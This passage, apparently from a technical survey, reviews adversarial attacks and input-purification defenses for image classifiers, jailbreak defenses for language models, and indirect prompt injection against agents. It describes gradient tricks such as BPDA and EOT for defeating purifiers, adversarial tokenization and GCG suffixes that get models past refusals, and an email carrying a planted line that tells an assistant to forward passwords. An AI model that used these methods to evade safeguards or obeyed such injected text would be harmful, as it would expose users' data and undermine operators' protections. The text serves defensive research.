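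Rounding disrupts the search for an attack because it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Suppose the input is a number x, a purifier g rounds it to the nearest ten, and the model makes an error if it receives a number above 53. The attacker may change x by up to 4 and tries to raise the score f(v) = v − 53, where v is the number the model receives.

At x = 52, the model receives 50 and answers correctly. Nearby inputs such as 51.9 and 52.1 also become 50, so the gradient of f(g(x)) is zero and gives a gradient-guided search no direction to follow. But the attacker can change the input to 56, which becomes 60 and causes an error. At x = 50, the gradient is also zero, but the purifier does protect this input, because everything from 46 to 54 becomes 50. Without the purifier, 54 would have caused an error. Since the gradient is zero in both cases, it can't be used to tell the safe input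 from the vulnerable one.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get around this with backward-pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker's program runs the real purifier to find out what the model receives. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the purifier with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged, which gives

```
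gradient of f(g(x)) at x = a   ≈   gradient of f(v) at v = g(a)
```

In the example, a is 52 and g(a) is 50. The slope of f at 50 is 1, so the program keeps raising x until the rounded value jumps to 60. The approximation is wrong at every step but still gives a useful direction.

Random defenses need a different technique. Xie and colleagues resized each image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. An attack that works for one combination often fails for the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, looks for a change that works on average over the random transformations t:

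```
∇ E[ f(t(x)) ]  =  E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ]  ≈  (1/k) · Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x)),   i = 1, …, k
```

EOT draws k random transformations, computes the gradient through each, and averages the results. Suppose the slope of the attacker's objective with respect to one pixel is +2 under half of the transformations and −1 under the rest. The average slope is +0.5, so raising the pixel helps the attacker overall, but a search that uses one transformation at a time will often lower it. Xie's team had called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible", but EOT needs only a sample of them at each step.

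Athalye and colleagues used the two techniques, separately or together, on defenses from a single conference, ICLR 2018:

| Defense | Test images and limit | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's strongest transformation | ImageNet, about 1% of image size | over 60% | 0% |
| Xie's random resizing | ImageNet, 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
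| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding rounds each color value and writes it as a row of ones followed by zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. It had also hidden the gradient during training, so the model had trained on weak attacks.

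Defense-GAN held up better because its search for the closest image the generator can produce is imperfect. The researchers found images that the generator could produce and the classifier mislabeled. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, but the actual search often returned different ones, so an attack using BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examines nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed, without a proof, to be robust against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven of them depended on gradients that were missing, random or unusable. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The paper also lists warning signs of such a defense. One is that an attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit. An attacker with that freedom should always succeed, since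 they could replace the image with a different one, so the failure means that the attack is flawed. Another sign is that an attack without gradients does better than one that uses them.

Designers of defenses later began to include adaptive attacks in their tests, but the attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed 13 published defenses that had already been tested against adaptive attacks by their designers. No single strategy worked on all 13. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs an attack tuned to it.

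### DiffPure

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, revived interest in purification. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to build a purifier called DiffPure, which first adds noise to the attacked image xₐ:

```
x(t*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε
```

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each color value. The designer sets t*, the amount of noising, between 0 and 1. As t* rises, α falls from 1 toward 0. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

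Nie's team set t* to 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which makes α about 0.90 with the usual noise schedule. On a color scale from −1 to 1, the added noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly five times the maximum change of 0.06 that an attack at 8/255 can make to each value. The diffusion model replaces the detail lost to the noise with detail typical of clean images.

Adding noise provably brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. But more noise also hides more of the object, so the noise level t* has to be a compromise. At any useful setting, the two distributions still differ, and an attacker can try to exploit the difference. An exact canonicalizer leaves no such difference for the changes it covers.

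DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.64% on 512 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations limited to 8/255. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, using expectation over transformation (EOT) with 20 random purifications. The best comparable adversarially trained model without extra data reached 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 40.93% and 44.39%, depending on the classifier.

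In the same paper, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when the denoising process used less randomness. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defense, but accuracy would also fall if randomness had mainly been making the attack's gradients less accurate. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) later tested an attacker who knows the random choices in advance, and concluded that these purifiers depend on randomness to evade the attack and do little to remove the attacker's changes.

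### Better attacks on the same purifier

To compute the exact gradient through DiffPure, an attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, each of which runs a large network. Storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, so Nie's team used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation. This method needs little memory but introduces numerical errors.

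In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked the purifier using an approximation of it that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The approximation is small enough to compute its gradient directly. They used this gradient in projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image along the gradient and brings it back within the limit. Their attack took 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step.

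*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) solved the memory problem by saving only the image after each step and recomputing everything else when needed. The attack tries both to make the classifier fail and to push the partly denoised images away from the corresponding noisy ones. The second goal gives the search a signal early in the long chain of steps.

All the following figures are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same type of classifier:

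| Attack | Source of the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | treats the purifier as doing nothing | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, Nie and colleagues | adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack, Lee and Kim | cheaper imitation | 63.60% |
| DiffAttack | recomputation, with a second goal | 46.88% |
| PGD with EOT | cheaper imitation | 46.84% |

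The defense is the same throughout, so the range of almost 35 percentage points comes from the attacks. For comparison, Lee and Kim report 66.01% under PGD for an adversarially trained classifier of the same type. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffAttack reduced one of DiffPure's figures from 40.93% to 28.13%.

BPDA, which had broken JPEG compression, was the least effective attack in these experiments. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that compression and blurring leave a clean image almost unchanged, so an attacker loses little by ignoring them when computing gradients. A diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably, which makes the same approximation less accurate.

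Results from Lee and Kim's attack also contradicted some design advice. Nie's team had reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Under the stronger attack, adding purification to one such classifier lowered its robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%. Another purifier, GDMP, guides denoising to keep the result similar to the input. With one similarity measure, guidance raised accuracy on clean images from 87.70% to 93.75% but cut robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%. Keeping the result close to the input presumably also preserves more of the attack.

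### How many purifications to count

DiffPure's output is random, so the same attacked image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. Most early tests purified the final image only once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that a single trial underestimates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the image.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected several errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients through purifiers. For example, rounding made the attack evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the defense. They then ran AutoAttack on DiffPure with 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and a larger classifier. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when the classifier had to be right after all ten purifications of an image, and 39.45% when the defense took a majority vote over the ten. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight purifications,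 one classifier's robust accuracy was 12.11% by the strict count and 29.69% by majority vote.

The strict figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones. If each purification of every attacked image independently had a 16% chance of causing an error, a test with one purification per image would give a robust accuracy of 84%. The strict count, which requires all ten purifications to succeed, would give 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%. The strict count suits an upload filter that lets people retry as often as they like. For a system that purifies an image several times and votes, 39.45% is the better guide. That figure is still lower than the 51.13% that Lee and Kim measured for this larger classifier.

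Kassis's team also tried an attack that can change individual color values by more than 8/255, as long as a network trained to imitate human judgments of similarity rates the picture as similar enough to the original. The attack makes smooth changes that affect neighboring pixels together. Random noise hides isolated pixel changes well, but these broader changes survive it. DiffPure with voting kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These results don't contradict the figures for 8/255, since the attacker has more freedom. They show that a limit on individual color values excludes some changes that people wouldn't notice.

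MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the result. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues found that the attack used in this test was missing a gradient, a problem Athalye and colleagues had described five years earlier. By default, the software ignored the only path through which the input affects the output, so the attack had almost no information about the defense. After Kassis and colleagues corrected this, robust accuracy fell to 25.78% with a vote over 128 purifications.

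### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations are more demanding, though not uniformly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier with 200 steps of PGD and 20 random samples per step, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *TARO* (2026) includes the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*. Under that attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% with two basic diffusion purifiers, while TARO's purifier held up substantially better. Researchers outside the TARO team have had little time to attack it.

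Some evaluations still use fixed attacks. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) prepared its attacked images against a classifier with no defense, and they reduced its accuracy to 0%. Purification restored it to 65.6%, close to the 69.0% on clean images. This is good evidence that purification works against an attacker who doesn't expect it, but DiffPure's history suggests that the result predicts little about an attacker who does.

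The computing time that strong attacks need is one reason for the gaps. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers that use image compression, also attacked a diffusion purifier for comparison. The first attempt failed to find useful gradients and left accuracy at 69%, which a designer who stopped there could have published as evidence that the purifier worked. The second attempt succeeded, but took two days on two data-center graphics processors.

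Researchers have also applied purifiers to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) presents DiffCAP, which adds noise to an image until a network's numerical summary of the image stabilizes, then removes the noise. *CoDefend* (2025) combines a diffusion purifier with a defense that adjusts the text prompt.

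The most informative test of this kind concerns a shopping agent. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, built the agent on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and showed it web pages with five products. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product so that the agent will choose it. The limit is 64/255, which leaves visible marks but doesn't stop people from recognizing the product. In the fixed version of the test, the attacker knows the agent's model but not the purifier. In the adaptive version, the attacker optimizes the photo through the purifier. The first two columns of figures below show how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 attacked pages:

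| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Accuracy lost on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% | 3.0 points |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% | 3.4 points |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% | 3.0 points |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% | 5.3 points |

The diffusion purifier is a faster version of an earlier one, Divide-and-Conquer. It clearly beats compression, even against the adaptive attacker, while reducing performance on clean pages by the same amount. The 80.8% is the best result for an image purifier against an adaptive attacker in a realistic task. However, Lin and colleagues call their adaptive figures upper bounds, and their main attack took 60 steps with two random samples each, whereas Lee and Kim used 200 steps with 20 samples. DiffPure also looked strong until researchers put more effort into the gradients, and the same may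 happen with this purifier.

On a smaller set of 20 pages, DiffCAP protected 25% of the pages from the fixed attack and 10% from the adaptive one. It did not detect that the altered photos needed more noise. Lin's team found the same weakness in a second purifier that chooses the amount of noise for each image. That purifier protected 56.7% of the pages from the fixed attack, while a fixed amount of noise that reduced performance on clean pages equally protected 75.0%. An attacker who can make an altered photo look normal can apparently also make such a purifier add less noise to it.

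An attacker doesn't need to know a purifier's exact settings. In another test on photographs containing text, the researchers prepared attacks to survive JPEG compression at quality settings from 60 to 95. A defender who compressed to quality 20 kept 70.6% accuracy. When the researchers added an attack prepared for settings from 10 to 95, accuracy fell to 58.5%.

The same photographs showed that purification can make an agent worse at reading text in images, a problem that tests on classifiers had missed. Many diffusion purifiers first shrink an image to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model expects, which leaves a dog recognizable but makes small print illegible. (Attackers can also target the resizing itself.) Shrinking the photographs reduced the agent's accuracy on questions about their text by 35.7 points. Purifying them at full size in overlapping tiles reduced it by 10.8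 points on average with a single purification, and by 4.0 points with a vote over 20.

### A certificate from random noise

Every robust accuracy above is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analyzed in 2019, provides a lower bound. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the result.

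Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so denoised smoothing removes the noise from each copy before classifying it. This resembles DiffPure, but the proof applies to the denoiser and classifier together as a single unknown function. It holds however well either one works, though a bad denoiser makes the margin smaller.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The certified radius is

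```
R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )
```

The winning label cannot change if the attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance of less than R. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the color values. If all the other labels together have probability 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Moving the image by a distance r also moves the center of the bell curve from which the noisy copies are drawn. Because the old and new curves overlap, the probability of the winning label falls, in the worst case, from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

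Suppose σ is 0.25, on a color scale from 0 to 1, and p_A is 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker who changes only one color value could change it by 148 of the 255 steps without affecting the label. But a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 150,528 color values, and if the attacker changes all of them equally, the certificate covers less than half a step per value. A change of 8/255 to every value has a length of about 12.2, or 21 times the certified radius.

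The system estimates p_A by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.95. Certifying a much larger radius requires more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes images harder to recognize. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined a diffusion model with an existing classifier and certified correct labels for 71% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, no later attack within that radius can lower this figure.

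The certificate covers only the system that takes the vote, so a company that uses the same denoiser but classifies one copy per image to save time has no guarantee. Kassis and colleagues object that certification takes thousands of samples per image and that attackers can exceed the certified radius with changes people won't notice. Their smooth attack is not limited by that radius. Rotating a picture slightly or shifting it by a pixel can also move it much farther than 0.58, although it looks the same to a person.

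Certified labels can still be wrong, as the altered handwritten digits showed. The certificate also does not protect against readable text that an attacker adds to an image. For example, a written instruction to a shopping agent to choose a certain product changes many pixels by far more than the certified radius, and a purifier that keeps small print legible will keep the instruction legible too.

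## Experiments with paraphrased and re-encoded prompts

Unlike images, text consists of discrete characters and words, so software can group some of its variants exactly. Researchers have done this for a prompt's spelling and for how it is split into tokens. Most other defenses that rewrite a user's prompt are approximate and aim to stop jailbreaks.

### Grouping misspellings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defends text classifiers against an attacker who may put one typo in each word. The attacker can insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighboring letters, but can't change a word's first or last letter. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under these rules.

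The canonicalizer RobEn starts from a list of 100,000 common words. It links two words if one typo in each can produce the same string. For example, "at" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". "At" and "about" share no such string, but both are linked to "abet", so all three words are in one connected component.

The simpler version of RobEn encodes each component as its most common word. If the vocabulary held only these three words, all of them and all their typos would become "at". The attacker would have no influence on the result, but the model couldn't distinguish "at" from "about".

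The other version gives up some of this stability to keep more information. It could give "about" its own code and leave "abet" with "at". When a typo could come from two words, RobEn uses the code of the more common one, so "aet" gets the code for "at" and "abot" gets the code for "about". Typos in "at" or "about" then don't change their codes. Only the rare word "abet" gives the attacker a choice, because misspelling it as "aet" produces the code for "at" and misspelling it as "abot" produces the code for "about".

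Most sentences offer so few choices that software can list every sequence of codes an attacker could produce and test the model on all of them. In one set of film reviews, 66% of the sentences had only one possible sequence. The resulting robust accuracy is exact, not an upper bound. The table shows averages over six classification tasks for BERT, a small language model from 2018:

| System | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy under attack |
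|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| BERT with RobEn, whole components | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with RobEn, split components | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The better version of RobEn lowers average ordinary accuracy by 10.1 points, and results vary widely between tasks. Its robust accuracy was 80.7% on film reviews but 49.8% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. RobEn encodes each word separately, so it can't use context to work out which word a typo came from. Jones and colleagues expect the approach to extend to synonyms, but consider inserted sentences and rearranged grammar harder to cover.

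### One string, many token sequences

Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and merges neighboring pieces according to an ordered list of rules until no rule applies. The same string therefore always produces the same tokens. For instance, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary.

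Anyone who can send tokens directly to a model can choose a different way to divide the text into tokens. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that models still understand text divided differently but refuse harmful requests less reliably. They searched for divisions that made a model comply with a request, without changing any of its characters. A grading system scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it answered the harmful request. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2. On another set of requests, the share that got past the safety classifier LlamaGuard rose from 33% to 56%.

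Geh and colleagues suggest that the models see so much text in their initial training that they learn to understand words split into tokens in many different ways. Safety training is much shorter and may teach them to refuse a request only when it is split in the standard way.

The remedy is to convert the tokens back into text and tokenize it again, which is exact canonicalization. Geh and colleagues prove that a series of small changes can turn any division of a string into any other, so the tokenizer's own division can serve as the normal form for all of them. They warn that retokenizing solves the problem completely only if no two tokens have the same text, and Llama 3 has 309,862 pairs that do. These duplicates matter to a user who needs one particular token of a pair, but they don't help an attacker, because two sequences that spell the same text still become identical when retokenized.

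A service that accepts only text already applies this defense, so the attack doesn't work through an ordinary chat window. People who run an open model on their own computers can bypass it, but they could also retrain the model to stop refusing.

### Paraphrasing against optimized suffixes

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search for a short string that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The string usually looks like gibberish. Small changes to it often make it ineffective, because the search picks tokens for their combined effect on particular models.

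Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it. The targets were three small chat models of the time. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests:

| Target model | With GCG suffix | With GCG suffix, paraphrased | Plain request, no suffix |
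|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

In one example, GPT-3.5 paraphrased a request for a plan to hack into a secure network as a request for a strategy to breach one. It dropped the adversarial suffix, and the target model refused. A good paraphraser keeps the meaning of the request but drops the suffix, which has no meaning to convey. Paraphrasing therefore lowers the attack's success rate to about the rate for requests without a suffix, and the protection comes from the target model's own refusals. Paraphrasing hardly helped Alpaca, which complied with 95% of requests without a suffix. Most of the small improvement came from GPT-3.5 refusing to paraphrase some of the requests.

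The defense also lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models answer ordinary instructions, by roughly 10 to 15%, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna, given that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information.

An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can try to make the suffix survive paraphrasing. Jain and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 as the paraphraser and full access to its weights. They found an input that made the paraphraser output exactly the ten-token attack string they had chosen. This shows that paraphrasing can fail against an attacker with full access, but it doesn't give a success rate for the complete attack. Jain and colleagues expected the attack to be much harder without access to the paraphraser.

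Jain and colleagues thought that rewriting inputs might work better as a defense for text than for images, because searching for attack strings was slow and the available methods were weak. They warned that this could change. Attackers can now use the gradient-free search methods of Nasr and colleagues, and language models can write jailbreaks in fluent prose.

Results for other attacks vary. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) tested paraphrasing by GPT models as a defense against one such jailbreak. The jailbreak's success rate on Llama 2 70B fell from 75% to 24%, the largest drop among the models tested.

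### Random changes and majority votes

Jain and colleagues also tried random retokenization, which is the opposite of a canonical division. For each prompt, the tokenizer skips 40% of its merges at random, which breaks the text into smaller pieces. This disrupts a suffix that depends on particular tokens, but it also affects the request itself:

| Target model | GCG suffix, normal tokens | GCG suffix, broken tokens | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, broken tokens |
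|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

After retokenization, two of the three models complied with more harmful requests that had no adversarial suffix. Geh and colleagues later exploited the same weakness, so a defense that splits text into tokens at random may help the attacker. Retokenization also reduced AlpacaEval scores from 54.4 to 47.6 for Vicuna and from 53.2 to 48.9 for Guanaco. An attack designed to counter retokenization did no better than the original suffix on these two models, but this was a weak test because the researchers had prepared the attack without the defense running.

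SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. A classifier judges whether each response is a jailbreak, and the system returns a response that matches the majority verdict. *SmoothLLM* reports that inserting random characters into a GCG suffix, or overwriting a block of it, cut the attack's success rate below 1% when the change affected only 10% of the characters.

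The vote amplifies whatever the noise does to an attack. Let p be the probability that one altered copy still produces a jailbreak, and N the number of copies. If the copies behave independently, the attack wins the vote with probability

```
P = Σ over k > N/2 of [ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k) ]
```

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N copies. With ten copies, an attack that survives the noise 20% of the time wins only 0.6% of votes, but one that survives 80% of the time wins 97%. The defense therefore works well against brittle strings, but can make an attack in ordinary language more reliable, since a model can read a persuasive story with a few typos in it. SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee has the same limitation. As *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) explains, it is based on the idea of a suffix that always fails once the noise has changed a certain number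 of its characters.

The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM showed some resistance to two adaptive attacks devised by its designers. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that random character changes give only moderate protection against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes the jailbreak. It adds that the changes can make ordinary prompts unintelligible to the model. Semantic smoothing replaces the random changes with rewrites that keep the meaning, then takes a similar vote. This should preserve ordinary prompts better, but also any attack that depends on meaning.

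### Recovering the prompt from the answer

In back-translation, the target model first answers the original prompt. Another model then reads only the answer and guesses a prompt that could have produced it. The target model receives this guessed prompt, and if it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. The attacker has only indirect control over the guessed prompt.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) gives an example in which a jailbreak asked GPT-3.5 to play a criminal mastermind planning a heist and told it how to begin its answer. GPT-3.5 complied, and the prompt guessed from its answer was "Steal from a high-value target." The guessed prompt left out the role-play and kept a request that a model can easily recognize as harmful.

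Hong and colleagues tested back-translation and SmoothLLM on 11 newer models. Six were commercial or hosted models, including GPT-5.2, and five were smaller open models that the researchers ran themselves. They used 100 harmful requests, with 16 attacks on the hosted models and 20 on the open ones. Attacks that search by querying could query the defended system. The success rates are averages over models and attacks:

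| Defense | Attack success, hosted models | Attack success, open models | Multiple-choice accuracy lost, hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 26.5% | 37.9% | none |
| SmoothLLM | 22.8% | 30.5% | 2.8 points |
| Back-translation | 4.6% | 10.3% | 78.5 points |

SmoothLLM had little effect here. The attacks on hosted models didn't include GCG, which needs access to a model's weights. The other attacks rely mostly on stories, disguises or persuasion. On the open models, SmoothLLM also turned safe responses into harmful ones for 11.3% of the plain requests, and it took 104 seconds per run on average.

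Back-translation stopped most attacks but made the models almost useless. On multiple-choice questions, a model that sees only the answer "B" can't work out what the question was. Refusals on these questions rose by only 5.3 points, far too little to explain the lost accuracy, so the version tested apparently returned the answer to the guessed prompt. The 2024 design uses that answer only to decide whether to refuse, so it should lose much less accuracy on ordinary questions.

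### How much a perfect rewriter could achieve

Suppose a rewriter removed every disguise from a prompt and passed on the underlying request in plain words. The attack would then succeed exactly as often as the plain request does. Hong and colleagues measured this rate for each model, so their results show how much such a rewriter could achieve:

| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Average under 16 attacks, no defense |
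|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 39.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.2% | 24.8% |

A perfect rewriter would eliminate the harmful answers from GPT-5.2 on these requests. For Ministral it would more than double them, because small models often fail to understand a disguised request that they would answer if it were plain. (Half of the 100 requests were ones that models tend to comply with, so the rates in the table are higher than they would be for a random sample.)

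The hosted models gave harmful answers to 10.3% of plain requests on average. The rate for back-translation was only 4.6%, so the system can't have been recovering the requests faithfully. It also lost accuracy, so it probably often failed to do what the prompt asked, whether or not the request was harmful.

### Text rewritten by language models

Newer models are much less sensitive to spelling and word choice. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier attack that adds typos, substitutes synonyms or rewords text without a specific plan. The attack succeeded at most 1.2% of the time against GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on tasks such as detecting spam and hate speech. In tests by Jones and colleagues, typos alone reduced BERT's accuracy to below 7%, although that attack searched for the most damaging typos.

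Sultana and colleagues then built a stronger attack from several language models. One explains why the classifier flagged a message, and another uses the explanation to plan a rewrite. A third writes the new version, and a fourth checks that it still means roughly the same. The cycle repeats up to eight times. To test paraphrasing as a defense, the researchers paraphrased the successful rewrites before classifying them. These are the results for GPT-4o:

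| Task | Attack success | Successful attacks undone by paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 21.6% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 25.2% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 2.2% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 1.4% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 10.0% |

Across both classifiers and two versions of the attack, paraphrasing undid between 0% and 40% of the successful attacks, even though the attacker had not tried to get past a paraphraser. The attack's rewrites are already fluent text, so they contain no brittle string for paraphrasing to break. For hate speech, Sultana and colleagues add that language models tend to avoid offensive wording when they paraphrase. The defense therefore removes evidence the classifier needs.

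Some of the attacks counted as successful may not be real successes. The researchers found that the rewritten comments were often less aggressive than the originals. In one, an insulting word for a woman became "this person". A classifier that lets such a comment through may be right, in which case a defense should not restore the original label. The spam results are better evidence, though many of the rewritten messages had lost their links and phone numbers, which a real spammer would have to put back.

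### Encoded requests

A user can also disguise a request by writing it in character codes, splitting up its words or presenting it as a programming task. Maloyan (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, concludes that normalizing the input neutralizes all three disguises. Normalization doesn't stop contextual misdirection, in which an innocent-looking task leads the model to do what it shouldn't. Maloyan recommends isolating the system's instructions from the user's text to defend against this.

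*Prompt Injection Attacks in Defended Systems* (Khomsky, Maloyan and Nutfullin, 2024) describes the 2024 competition that the attacks come from. Contestants tried to make GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reveal a secret protected by written instructions, a short program and a second language model. The program and the second model could change only the replies, so the competition did not test rewriting the prompts. Maloyan reports that a multi-layer defense reduced attack success from 90% to between 15% and 25%, but that is the combined effect of all its layers. The conclusion about normalization is therefore based more on how the attacks work than on a measurement.

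Decoding an encoded request lets the model refuse it as it normally would, and so does removing a GCG suffix. Misdirection, however, is already in plain language, so a faithful normalizer would have nothing to decode and would return the same misleading task. This reasoning agrees with the experiments on paraphrasing.

A normalizer can decode a fixed list of codes exactly, but an attacker can invent a new code and explain it in the prompt. The normalizer then has to interpret and follow the explanation. That takes a language model, which the attacker's text could also mislead.

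## Experiments with rewritten documents in an agent's context

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search the web, read email or change a calendar. Much of what it reads comes from third parties, so anyone who can add text to a web page, email or log that it reads can attempt indirect prompt injection.

In one respect, documents are easier to defend than user prompts. A defense has to preserve the instructions in a user's prompt, because they are the request. An agent that summarizes an email needs the facts in it but doesn't need to obey it, so a defense could in principle delete every instruction in the email. But many documents contain instructions the user wants to know about, such as the steps in a manual or a request from a colleague.

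### Four treatments of one email

Suppose a user asks when a meeting will take place, and the agent retrieves this email:

```
The budget meeting has moved to Thursday 12 March at 15:00.
Please bring last year's figures.
[a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's passwords]
```

A paraphrasing defense would reword the email but, if the paraphrase is faithful, keep the meaning of the third sentence.

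Marking, also called spotlighting, keeps a document's words and adds signals that they are data. A simple version puts delimiters around the email and tells the agent not to follow instructions between them. The counting argument in *The Defense Trilemma* doesn't rule out marking as a defense, so experiments have to show whether the agent ignores instructions in the marked text.

A sanitizer tries to find and delete the third sentence. It has to identify that sentence by meaning, and the second sentence is also an instruction.

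Reduction to fixed fields keeps only values that have an approved form:

```
date: 2026-03-12
start: 15:00
```

The planted sentence has no field to go into, but neither does the reminder about last year's figures.

### Eight defenses against an attacker with full access

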